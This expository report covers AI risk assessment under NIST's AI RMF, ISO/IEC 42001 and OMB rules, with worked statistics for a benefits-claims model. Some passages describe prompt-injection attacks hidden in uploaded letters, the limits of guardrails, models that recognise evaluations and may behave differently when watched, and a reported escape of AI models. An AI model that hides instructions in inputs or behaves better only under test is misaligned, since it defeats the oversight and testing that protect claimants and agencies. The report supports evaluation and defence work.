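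Other questions in the Playbook, such as "to what extent" a set of policies fosters public trust, are of little use for an audit because they have no wrong answer. An assessor also cannot fail an organisation for ignoring a suggestion unless the organisation, or someone with power over it, has adopted that suggestion as a requirement. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and users may borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like.

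A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. In July 2024 the agency published the Generative AI Profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), for systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks, which fall roughly into three groups:

- Faults in a model or its parts include confabulation (false statements made with confidence), dangerous or hateful content, harmful bias or excessive uniformity, and components from suppliers that nobody can trace.
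- Misuse and misplaced trust cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale disinformation, abusive sexual images, and users who rely on a system too much or become attached to it.
- Wider effects include environmental damage and the copying of protected work.

The twelfth risk, loss of privacy, belongs in all three groups.

According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the profile suggests more than 200 actions. Each has a code and a list of the risks it addresses, so an assessor can cite it precisely. Action MS-2.7-007, for example, is to red-team a system against prompt injection and other named attacks. Under MS-2.7-006, an organisation measures how many recommendations from its security checks it has carried out. An assessor could easily turn this into a criterion, such as completing 90% of serious fixes within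 30 days, although NIST supplies no figure.

The profile is uneven because NIST's working group concentrated on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where content came from). Three of the nine actions under MEASURE 2.7 are mainly about provenance, and one of those is a survey of user satisfaction. None of the three would have revealed the leak in the hospital's assistant.

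NIST also limited the profile to risks for which it had evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It cited research in which language models were little more help than a search engine in planning biological attacks. An assessor cannot apply that result to a model released in 2026.

NIST's more recent work is narrower and unfinished. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for critical infrastructure, which includes power and water systems. The profile is meant to help operators tell their suppliers what they need from a trustworthy system. Operators often need systems that behave predictably, fail safely and lose performance gradually under stress. An assessor could test for these properties more easily than for trustworthiness in general, but the note contains no requirements and is mainly a request to industry for examples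 and advice.

The Cyber AI Profile (Internal Report 8596) covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI and defences that use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to release an initial public draft later that year. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, after which its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile follows the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework, so an assessor who uses it for MEASURE 2.7 has to match those outcomes to the AI RMF's herself.

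NIST's draft security controls may turn out to be more useful, because an assessor can check individual controls more easily than a broad outcome such as resilience. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an outline of controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, a category that would include the X-ray software. The outline assumes that the organisation already has the controls in NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems.

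### Profiles and the problem with counting

An organisation can also write a profile of itself. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) distinguishes a current profile, which describes how the organisation manages AI now, from a target profile, which describes what it wants to achieve. The differences between them show what it still has to do. The hospital's current profile might state that it tests clinical AI only before purchase, and its target profile might state that it tests every quarter. The hospital could then plan for the staff and money that quarterly testing needs.

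NIST prescribes no format for profiles, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has published a template. The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* advises organisations to describe the system and its expected conditions of use, to consider stating what is out of scope, and to say whether the profile is current or target. An assessor needs to know which it is, because even a well-written target profile states only what a supplier intends to do and is not evidence that the supplier does it.

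The single figure managers often want, such as "we meet 60 of the 72 subcategories", is misleading, partly because an organisation could achieve all 19 subcategories in Govern and all 18 in Map, 51% of the total, before anyone tested a system. Some subcategories also depend on others. For example, MEASURE 2.6 depends on the risk tolerance in MAP 1.5.

Some subcategories also matter more than others. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives some of them priority. The profile is for developers of general-purpose models, which other companies adapt to many uses, so a developer's choices can affect thousands of products whose makers never saw the original tests.

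A hospital that achieves 66 subcategories but cannot turn its software off (MANAGE 2.4) may be in more danger than one that achieves only 40 but can turn it off. A better report would identify in advance the few outcomes that the organisation must achieve before using the system. It would list the rest as achieved, not achieved or not examined.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and GAO's accountability framework

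Two other documents come closer to what an auditor needs. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an organisation either meets or does not. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* gives auditors questions to ask and procedures to follow.

| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | GAO's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2023 | December 2023 | June 2021 |
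| Main users | Organisations that build, buy or run AI | Organisations that want a management system for AI | Federal agencies and their auditors |
| Form | 72 outcomes | Requirements in seven clauses, and 38 controls | Practices on governance, data, performance and monitoring, with audit questions and procedures |
| Subject | Whatever the user selects | How the organisation manages AI | An agency's governance and its individual AI systems |
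| Formal result | None | A certificate, usually valid for three years | An auditor's findings |

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. Dhiman explains that accredited bodies carry it out and normally return each year for a surveillance audit. The organisation must assess its AI risks and the impact of systems that could seriously affect people or society, so an auditor can refuse a certificate to a hospital that has done no impact assessment. But the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. An auditor therefore has no figure in the standard to cite against a hospital that has followed its procedures and accepted software that misses 5% of urgent cases.

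GAO's framework is the most useful of the three for planning an audit, because GAO wrote it partly for people who inspect other organisations' systems. NIST also drew on it and lists it as a resource for documentation questions throughout the Playbook's chapter on Govern. The framework does not set pass marks, so an auditor who asks GAO's questions about a model's performance still needs the agency's own targets to judge the answers.

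Many organisations use crosswalks, tables that match the parts of one framework to the parts of another. The Secure Controls Framework is a private catalogue of controls. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the AI RMF to those controls and grades each match. For example, the first category of Govern is a "subset of" one control but only "intersects with" others. Simpler tables omit these grades, so readers may mistake a partial overlap for an equivalence.

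Dhiman argues that crosswalks also hide differences that a table cannot remove. The AI RMF is guidance on managing risk over a system's life, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation, and the European Union's AI Act is a law that sets duties for particular systems and companies. A crosswalk can help an assessor find documents, since the same inventory may serve all three, but she cannot transfer a finding from one to another. For example, the hospital's ISO certificate might cover only its appointment-booking system and so provide no evidence about the X-ray software.

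### How assessments go wrong

In paper compliance, an organisation writes the documents and carries on as before. The dates often reveal this, for example when every policy was written in the month before the assessment. The text may also repeat the Playbook almost word for word or name a department that the organisation doesn't have. An assessor can choose one real event, such as the last software update, and ask for every record that the policies required for it. If the hospital's policy requires a new test after each update and the file contains no test, the policy did not affect what happened.

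A narrow scope is harder to notice because everything inside it may be in order. The supplier of the email assistant might submit a good report on the language model but leave out the connection to patient records. The hospital might examine the software at its main site while a small clinic uses an older version. An assessor can find such gaps by comparing the stated scope with purchase records, the AI inventory and past incidents. If most complaints concern something the assessment excludes, someone set the scope too narrowly, whether by accident or on purpose.

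The organisation may also choose which evidence the assessor sees. A supplier that ran twenty tests can submit only the best five without lying about any of them. Signs of selection include gaps in the numbering of test reports, samples with no failures, and managers who sit in on every interview. The assessor should ask for the full list of tests or cases and pick from it herself. If the supplier refuses, she can still report on what she saw, but she should state that the supplier selected it.

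Organisations can make this problem less likely before an assessor arrives. In the Playbook entry for GOVERN 2.1, NIST suggests putting development and testing under separate management and writing policies to identify and prevent conflicts of interest.

### Does the framework reward process over safety?

Critics can point out that an organisation may do everything in the AI RMF and still release a dangerous system. The framework's wording supports them. Under MEASURE 2.8, 2.10 and 2.11, an organisation examines or evaluates transparency, privacy and fairness and documents the results, but neither these provisions nor MEASURE 2.7 set a minimum. MEASURE 2.6 leaves the minimum to the organisation.

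NIST's defence is that it wrote the framework for organisations of every size in every sector. A music service can recommend the wrong song one time in ten without hurting anyone, but a hospital could not accept that error rate in detecting collapsed lungs. Any single limit on errors would be too strict for the music service or too loose for the hospital. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste resources an organisation needs for its most serious problems.

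This is a good reason not to set a universal pass mark, but it doesn't explain why a profile for one sector or technology should lack one too. The Generative AI Profile covers a single technology, and NIST still left the thresholds to its users. NIST could also have kept the framework flexible while asking every organisation to set its criteria before testing and show them to the people who rely on the result. A music service could have done this as easily as a hospital.

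*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, a Tech Policy Press article by the Berkeley team behind the profile for general-purpose models, called for mandatory standards and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. Enforcement would deal with organisations that ignore the guidance, but it would not by itself turn rules about paperwork into rules about safety. Dhiman notes that scholars have criticised the EU's AI Act, which is binding, for relying heavily on procedure.

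Better procedures can sometimes prevent harm directly, for example when the night shift doesn't know who can turn the software off. The criticism is strongest when the danger lies in what the model itself can do, because clear roles and complete records will not make a model less capable of helping with a cyberattack. In those cases, an assessor needs test results and a limit to compare them with.

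NIST did not establish in version 1.0 whether using the AI RMF reduces harm. Its section on effectiveness describes "expected benefits", which are mostly improvements to process, such as clearer procedures for deciding whether to deploy a system. The number of organisations that have adopted the framework would not show whether it reduces harm either.

A study of the framework's effects would face several difficulties. Hospitals that adopt the framework may already have been more careful than others. They may also report more incidents afterwards because they have started to look for them, which would make the framework appear harmful. And since users can choose their own subcategories, two adopters may have little in common. A convincing study would follow hospitals before and after they adopted a stated set of subcategories, alongside similar hospitals that did not. It would measure something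 they all already record, such as the time between an X-ray and treatment for a collapsed lung.

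## Testing a system and reading the results

A limit such as 4 missed cases in 200 is useful only if someone can measure the system against it. NIST calls this work TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for an international standard for TEVV, uses "evaluation" as the general term for finding out by a documented method whether, or how far, a system meets a set of criteria. This includes an auditor's comparison of a system with its criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals, and testing is one method of evaluating.

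Suppose a state agency buys a model that sends simple benefit claims straight to payment and holds doubtful ones for a caseworker. Verification checks that the supplier built what the agency specified, for example that the model reads only the permitted parts of a claim. Validation checks that the model meets the agency's needs in practice, which requires knowledge of its claimants and staff. If the specification omitted claims in Spanish, the model could pass verification but fail validation. Testing follows a strict, repeatable procedure, such as running 1,000 stored claims through the model and counting the errors. Interviews with caseworkers can be part of an evaluation but are not a test in this sense.

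NIST took comments on the outline until September 2025 and still lists the document as a draft outline. It plans to pass a fuller text to the US committee for international AI standards, where it will have no more say than any other contributor. The standard will not prescribe particular tests because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft numbered AI 200-2, offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's objectives. Comments on that draft closed on 6 October.

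### What to measure, on which data, against what

The model's errors have different consequences. Paying an ineligible claimant costs the benefits agency money, while holding an eligible claimant's money may leave that person unable to pay the rent. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. If the agency cares most about hardship, it should measure how many eligible claimants the model wrongly delays.

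The agency then needs claims for which it knows the right answer. Past decisions are the obvious source, but if caseworkers often rejected eligible people from one group, the records list those people as ineligible. They are then left out of the count of eligible people the model rejected, and the model looks fairer than it is. The agency could ask experienced staff to decide a sample of old claims again without seeing the original outcomes.

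The agency also needs a human baseline, which NIST notes many evaluations lack. If caseworkers used to delay 10% of eligible claimants in one group and 18% in another, a model with rates of 7.5% and 15% would reduce delays for both groups but narrow the gap only from 8 percentage points to 7.5. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the agency's criterion is based on the delay rates or the gap between them.

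Finally, the agency has to decide when to test again. NIST's outline treats evaluation results as time-bound, since both a system and its surroundings can change. An update to the model or a new benefit rule is a reason to repeat the test, even if the next scheduled one is months away.

Four kinds of test answer different questions, and a good result in one cannot replace another:

| Kind of test | What the testers do | A question for the benefits agency |
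|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Run a fixed set of tasks and score the answers by computer | How often does the model sort stored claims correctly? |
| Adversarial test (red-teaming) | Try to make the system fail | Can someone get a false claim paid by hiding instructions in an uploaded letter? |
| Human uplift study | Compare people who have the tool with people who do not | Do caseworkers make better decisions with the model? |
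| Monitoring in use | Measure the system after it goes live | Have wrongful delays risen since the rules changed? |

### A worked example: delays in two groups

Suppose the agency tests the model on 520 claims from eligible people. The model wrongly delays 30 of the 400 claimants in group A and 18 of the 120 in group B. Overall, it delays 48 of 520, or 9.2%, so it would pass if the agency had only set a 10% limit on the overall rate. The separate rates are 7.5% for group A and 15% for group B, a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

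A different 520 claims would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation. For two rates p measured on n claims each, it is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n for the two groups:

√(0.075 × 0.925 / 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 120) ≈ 0.0352, or 3.52 points

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap:

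7.5 ± 1.96 × 3.52 = 7.5 ± 6.9, or 0.6 to 14.4 points

If the agency drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The formula assumes that the claims are independent and representative of those the model will process. If many of the claims came from one office with an unusual way of filling in forms, the real uncertainty would be larger.

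Suppose the agency's risk tolerance is a gap of 5 points. The measured gap of 7.5 points exceeds that limit, but the interval includes values on both sides of it. If the true gap were exactly 5 points, chance alone would produce a measured gap of 7.5 or more about 24% of the time. If a critic had to prove that the model exceeds the tolerance, or the agency had to prove that it doesn't, this result would not be enough.

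The agency should decide before the test who bears the burden of proof. For safety, the AI RMF expects the organisation to demonstrate that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. The agency could adopt the same rule for fairness, for example by requiring the upper end of the interval to be below 5 points. But this test is too small for that rule. A model that delayed 9.2% of each group, a gap of zero, would still have failed, because the interval would have reached 5.9 points.

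More data would narrow the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To cut the half-width from 6.9 points to 3, the agency needs (6.9/3)² ≈ 5.3 times as many claims, or about 2,110 from group A and 630 from group B. It could get the same precision with fewer claims by sampling more from group B, which is small and accounts for 86% of the variance (the square of the standard error). About 700 claims from A and 950 from B would be enough.

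If the gap stayed at 7.5 points, the new interval would run from 4.5 to 10.5 and still include the 5-point tolerance. The agency would need about 7.6 times the original data, with the same mix of groups, to raise the lower end above 5. Looking at the 18 delayed claims from group B first may be wiser. If 12 of them contain the same kind of foreign document that the model cannot read, the agency has found a fault it can fix without measuring the gap more precisely.

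### Benchmarks and what a score means

Benchmarks are easy to repeat, which makes them the most common kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide groups its practices under choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST wrote the guide for technical staff and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that an accurate system is not necessarily reliable. A model that sorts 90% of claims correctly on average could still give a different answer each time someone submits the same claim.

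The United States also belongs to NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes. The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out red-teaming and the interpretation of results, and it treats tests of agents as needing further methods.

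NIST covers part of that subject in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a finished report from February 2026. It separates two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The benefits agency wants generalized accuracy because it has to sort next month's claims, and the 520 old claims matter only as a sample.

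Generalized accuracy is less certain because the choice of questions adds to the error. For a test with n questions and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is:

(B + W/K) / n

Here B is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and W is the variance within a question, because the model answers it differently each time. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 questions, with B = 0.10 and W = 0.06. One attempt at each question gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Ten attempts at each reduce it only to 2.3, but one attempt at 400 questions reduces it to 2.0. Extra attempts help much more if the tester cares only about those 200 questions, since B then drops out of the formula.

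NIST tested 22 language models on three common benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The higher score in such a pair could mislead a buyer, because the model did better on the benchmark's questions but the evidence did not show that it would do better on similar ones.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. These statistical models can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions, only some of which testers can check. They can also reveal differences that an average doesn't show. For example, a set of AI models scored roughly 83% on both reading tables and identifying logical fallacies. They were more likely to give different answers to the same question on the fallacy task than on the table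 task, where they did much better on some questions than on others. A user could avoid the hard kinds of table, but would need repeated answers or a human check to catch the inconsistent answers about fallacies.

The analysis also raised doubts about GPQA-Diamond itself, a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for AI, or that the labels may be wrong. Either way, a supplier's claim that its model passed the "expert" questions needs some explanation.

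People have to judge some aspects of how a system performs. A tester can notice that a correct reply is too confusing to act on, which an automatic score would not show. NIST's ARIA pilot combines feedback from human testers with expert annotation to study how language models perform in realistic settings, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

### Attacks and the meaning of zero failures

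NIST's main reference for red-teaming is a taxonomy of attacks. NIST released a draft of the new edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The new edition focuses on AI agents and has a separate index of attacks on them, according to a NIST bulletin (2026).

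The taxonomy can help an assessor write a threat model and state what a test covered. At the benefits agency, someone might corrupt the model's training records or, once the model is in use, hide instructions in a letter. The report could state that testers acted as claimants, had only the public web form, did not know how the model worked and spent two weeks trying to get false claims paid. A reader would then know that the test did not cover a dishonest employee with access to the training data.

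Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result has not ruled out at the 95% level:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%

The limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of tests run without a failure. To lower it to 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 tests. With 100,000 claims a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures, so a system with no failures in testing could still fail about three times a day.

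Even this modest conclusion does not apply to attackers. The calculation treats future inputs as random draws from the same population as the tests, but an attacker searches for inputs that work. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 succeeds. A random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker who sends 10,000 random prompts has a chance of about 10%, and one who learns from each refusal may do far better. An attacker who finds a working prompt can reuse and share it, so the failure rate for the next hundred false claims could be close to 100%.

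The agency therefore learns more about what a determined fraudster could do from a report that "three specialists found nothing in four weeks" than from a failure rate.

### The proof that NIST announced in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a model from giving out forbidden content. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and a co-author of the attack taxonomy, wrote the proof, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in its May–June issue. NIST presented the proof as support for continuous monitoring instead of a "one and done" approach to security.

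Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some of these prompts. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a "checker", which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then has three steps:

1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest forbidden prompt, an attacker could put a harmless sentence in front of it and get a longer one that is still forbidden.
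2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some x, and then prints x. The program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n (20 bits for a million) plus a fixed amount of code. For a large enough n, it is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it has printed a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept the statement for any x, although it is often true.

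The method comes from Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. Vassilev concludes that no policy will block every adversarial prompt.

That conclusion goes further than the proof. The statement that the checker cannot prove concerns the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev also takes x from the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the argument does not produce an unacceptable prompt that gets through. A rule that blocks every prompt would stop every attack, but it would also block every useful request. Any proof that attacks must succeed therefore has to assume something about the useful requests that a guardrail lets through.

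*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) covers this trade-off for filters on a model's outputs. If a model can produce any text, a filter can block all the forbidden outputs and nothing else only if the policy is decidable, meaning a program can always work out whether an output is allowed. A ban on printing nine-digit numbers is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is not, because no general method can predict what every program will do. For an undecidable policy, any filter that stops all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

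Real systems limit the length of a prompt, and Vassilev offers a second theorem for them. In one branch of its proof, short programs can print every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false. The theorem counts as satisfied because the checker does not accept the statement, but a checker should not accept a false one. Because the set of possible prompts is finite, a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be an exact filter. Such a list is logically possible, but Vassilev points out that nobody could build or test one for a modern system, because it would take too many resources.

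The proof also does not establish a failure rate, how rare the dangerous prompts are, how long an attacker would need to find one, or how often to test. NIST notes that the proof does not give attackers a method of attack and that defenders can still make attacks harder.

Vassilev's practical advice has stronger support than the theorem gives it. Vassilev writes that people can phrase a harmful request in far more ways than anyone can test, and that a large public competition in 2025 found a nearly perfect success rate for prompt attacks on AI agents. NIST therefore recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. For an assessor, this means that a supplier's promise of a permanently unbreakable filter is not credible, but the theorem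 is not a reason for a supplier to stop testing.

### Does the tool make people better at a task?

A human uplift study compares how people perform with an AI tool to how they perform under the status quo, usually in a randomised controlled trial. At the benefits agency, researchers could randomly assign half the caseworkers to use the model, give both halves the same claims and compare their decisions. Random assignment matters because caseworkers who volunteer to use the model may already be better at the job.

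In AI safety, the task is often a dangerous one, such as the laboratory work needed to make a virus. A model may score well on virology questions without helping a beginner who cannot handle the equipment. It may also help someone who knows few scientific facts plan the work, which a question-and-answer benchmark would miss.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the problems with using randomized controlled trials to study advanced AI. For example, if the developer updates the model halfway through a trial, early and late participants will have used different tools. The comparison group may also use another chatbot at home, which would make the tested one look less helpful.

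Small trials can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose 10 of 40 beginners complete a dangerous task with an ordinary search engine, and 14 of another 40 do so with a model. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the formula from the benefits example gives a 95% interval from −10 to +30. An evaluator might report "no significant uplift", even though the data are consistent with the model more than doubling the success rate. A developer who wants to rule out a large increase has to state what counts as large and recruit enough people to detect it.

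A test result also becomes outdated as models improve. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a laboratory study in which language models did not give novices a clear advantage. One explanation was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing the work. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyzed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. For example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both right. If bad advice held the novices back in 2025, a better model could remove that barrier without any change in their skill. But the reanalysis measured only the advice, so only a new trial could show whether people now do better in the laboratory.

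NIST released the initial public draft of its guidance on these studies, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February 2027.

### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model can then repeat an answer without being able to solve similar problems. If it has memorised a share c of the questions and solves a share a of the rest, its score is c + (1 − c)a. A model that can solve 80% of such questions but has memorised 30% of the test will score 86%. Running the benchmark again will not remove the extra six points.

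The usual remedy is to keep the test questions secret. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley (2026), *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It starts with large models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders cannot check whether secret questions are fair or the official answers correct. The questions may also leak if testers send them to a model running on its developer's computers and the developer keeps the logs. The benefits agency can avoid much of this problem by testing on recent claims that it has never shared.

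A more serious problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. Detection alone does not prove this, but if a model does behave better when it notices a test, all 300 clean results could come from behaviour that users will never see. A larger sample would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested.

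Testers can make the test look more like ordinary work and compare its results with records from actual use. They can also study what happens inside the model, though NIST lists as an open question how and when a model's written reasoning and internal activity give more reliable measurements than its outputs alone. According to PYMNTS, the escape of OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 strengthened calls for more realistic testing. But a capable agent with realistic access to the internet has more ways to cause harm during the test.

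### Monitoring after release

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement after a system has gone into at least partial use. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It is a final document, but it describes problems and open questions rather than giving instructions.

The report divides monitoring into six categories. The benefits agency could track whether the model still sorts claims correctly (functionality), whether the service stays online (operations) and whether caseworkers understand the model's output (human factors). It could also watch for attacks (security), check that the model follows benefits law (compliance) and study the model's effect on claimants' lives (large-scale impacts).

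The agency learns that it wrongly delayed a claim when a caseworker approves it, perhaps weeks later. But it may never learn about an ineligible claim that the model sent straight to payment, because nobody reviews those claims afterward. To catch such errors, it needs to fully check a random sample of paid claims, even if they all look normal.

Participants in NIST's workshops did not settle how often to monitor. In the worked example, if the agency receives 520 eligible claims each month, a monthly estimate of the gap between the groups will be uncertain by about plus or minus 6.9 points. The agency would need between five and six months of claims to reduce that uncertainty to 3 points. Checking more often would not reduce it and would create false alarms. Even if the true gap never changed, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of twelve monthly intervals did not contain it.

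The agency could therefore review the gap over a rolling six months and react to a successful attack the same day. A rolling figure is a poor guide just after an update, because the old version sorted most of the claims in it. To compare the two versions quickly, the agency can run both on the same recent claims and examine the ones they sort differently. If the new version delays 25 eligible claimants whom the old one would have paid and pays only 5 whom the old one would have delayed, staff have good reason to stop the update without waiting six months.

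## Where laws, contracts and supervisors rely on the framework

NIST cannot make an organisation act on a bad test result, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a state attorney general, a customer or a bank examiner sometimes can. They rarely enforce the AI RMF itself. OMB wrote separate rules for federal agencies, Texas gives companies a legal defence that refers to NIST's work, and bank examiners rely on banking law. How much of the framework an organisation can safely ignore therefore depends on who has power over it.

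### Federal agencies and "high-impact" AI

The main rules for federal agencies are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum doesn't mention the AI RMF, but it requires many of the same practices. It replaced a 2024 OMB memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had its own minimum practices for AI that affects the public's rights and safety.

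The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, access to services, or health. The use is still high-impact if a person approves the decision. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening applicants for federal jobs and detecting benefit fraud.

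Suppose a federal agency uses a model to decide which disability payments to suspend for suspected fraud. It has to carry out seven practices, each of which roughly matches an outcome in the AI RMF:

| Practice | What the agency must do | Closest AI RMF outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run tests that reflect expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks | MEASURE 2.3 |
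| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and possible effects on the public | MAP 5.1 |
| Monitoring | Look for falling performance, security problems and unlawful effects | MANAGE 4.1 |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it | GOVERN 2.2 |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable, and add a fail-safe where practicable | GOVERN 3.2 |
| Appeals | Give affected people a prompt human review and, when appropriate, an appeal | MEASURE 3.3 |
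| Feedback | Let users and the public comment on the system, where appropriate | GOVERN 5.1 |

The agency must stop using the model if it cannot properly reduce the risks, but OMB sets no pass mark for the tests, such as a maximum number of wrongly suspended payments. An assessor will still need the agency's own criterion.

Agencies often cannot inspect a supplier's model. In that case, OMB allows them to query the system and study the answers, or to give the supplier test data and get the results back. With the second method, the supplier could train its system on the test data. OMB warns agencies to prevent this, so an agency that hands over test data should forbid the supplier to keep it.

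Someone within the agency who took no part in developing the system must independently review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign. This is stricter than MEASURE 1.3 in the AI RMF because it records who accepted the risk after reading the reviewer's objections.

The reviewer cannot block the system, though. OMB wants officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the programme's results. At the benefits agency, this could be the manager whose target is to reduce fraud. That manager knows the work well but has a reason to overlook wrongly suspended payments.

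Each agency also has a Chief AI Officer, who oversees compliance and keeps the inventory of AI uses. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reported that at least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024. The same officer must promote AI adoption, which may make it awkward to stop a popular system.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely end it. There is no fine, and OMB wrote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. A person whose payment the agency wrongly suspended would have to challenge the suspension under benefits law or some other statute.

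### Three ways out of the minimum practices

An agency can avoid some or all of these practices in three ways:

- **A determination** states that a use on OMB's list is not really high-impact. An official has to explain this to the Chief AI Officer in writing.
- **A waiver** excuses a high-impact use from one or more practices. The Chief AI Officer must find that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.
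- **A pilot** is exempt if it is small and short and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where practicable.

The Chief AI Officer cannot delegate waivers, must renew them every year, and must report each one to OMB within 30 days. As far as the law allows, agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and determination and the reasons for it, which journalists and auditors can use as a starting point.

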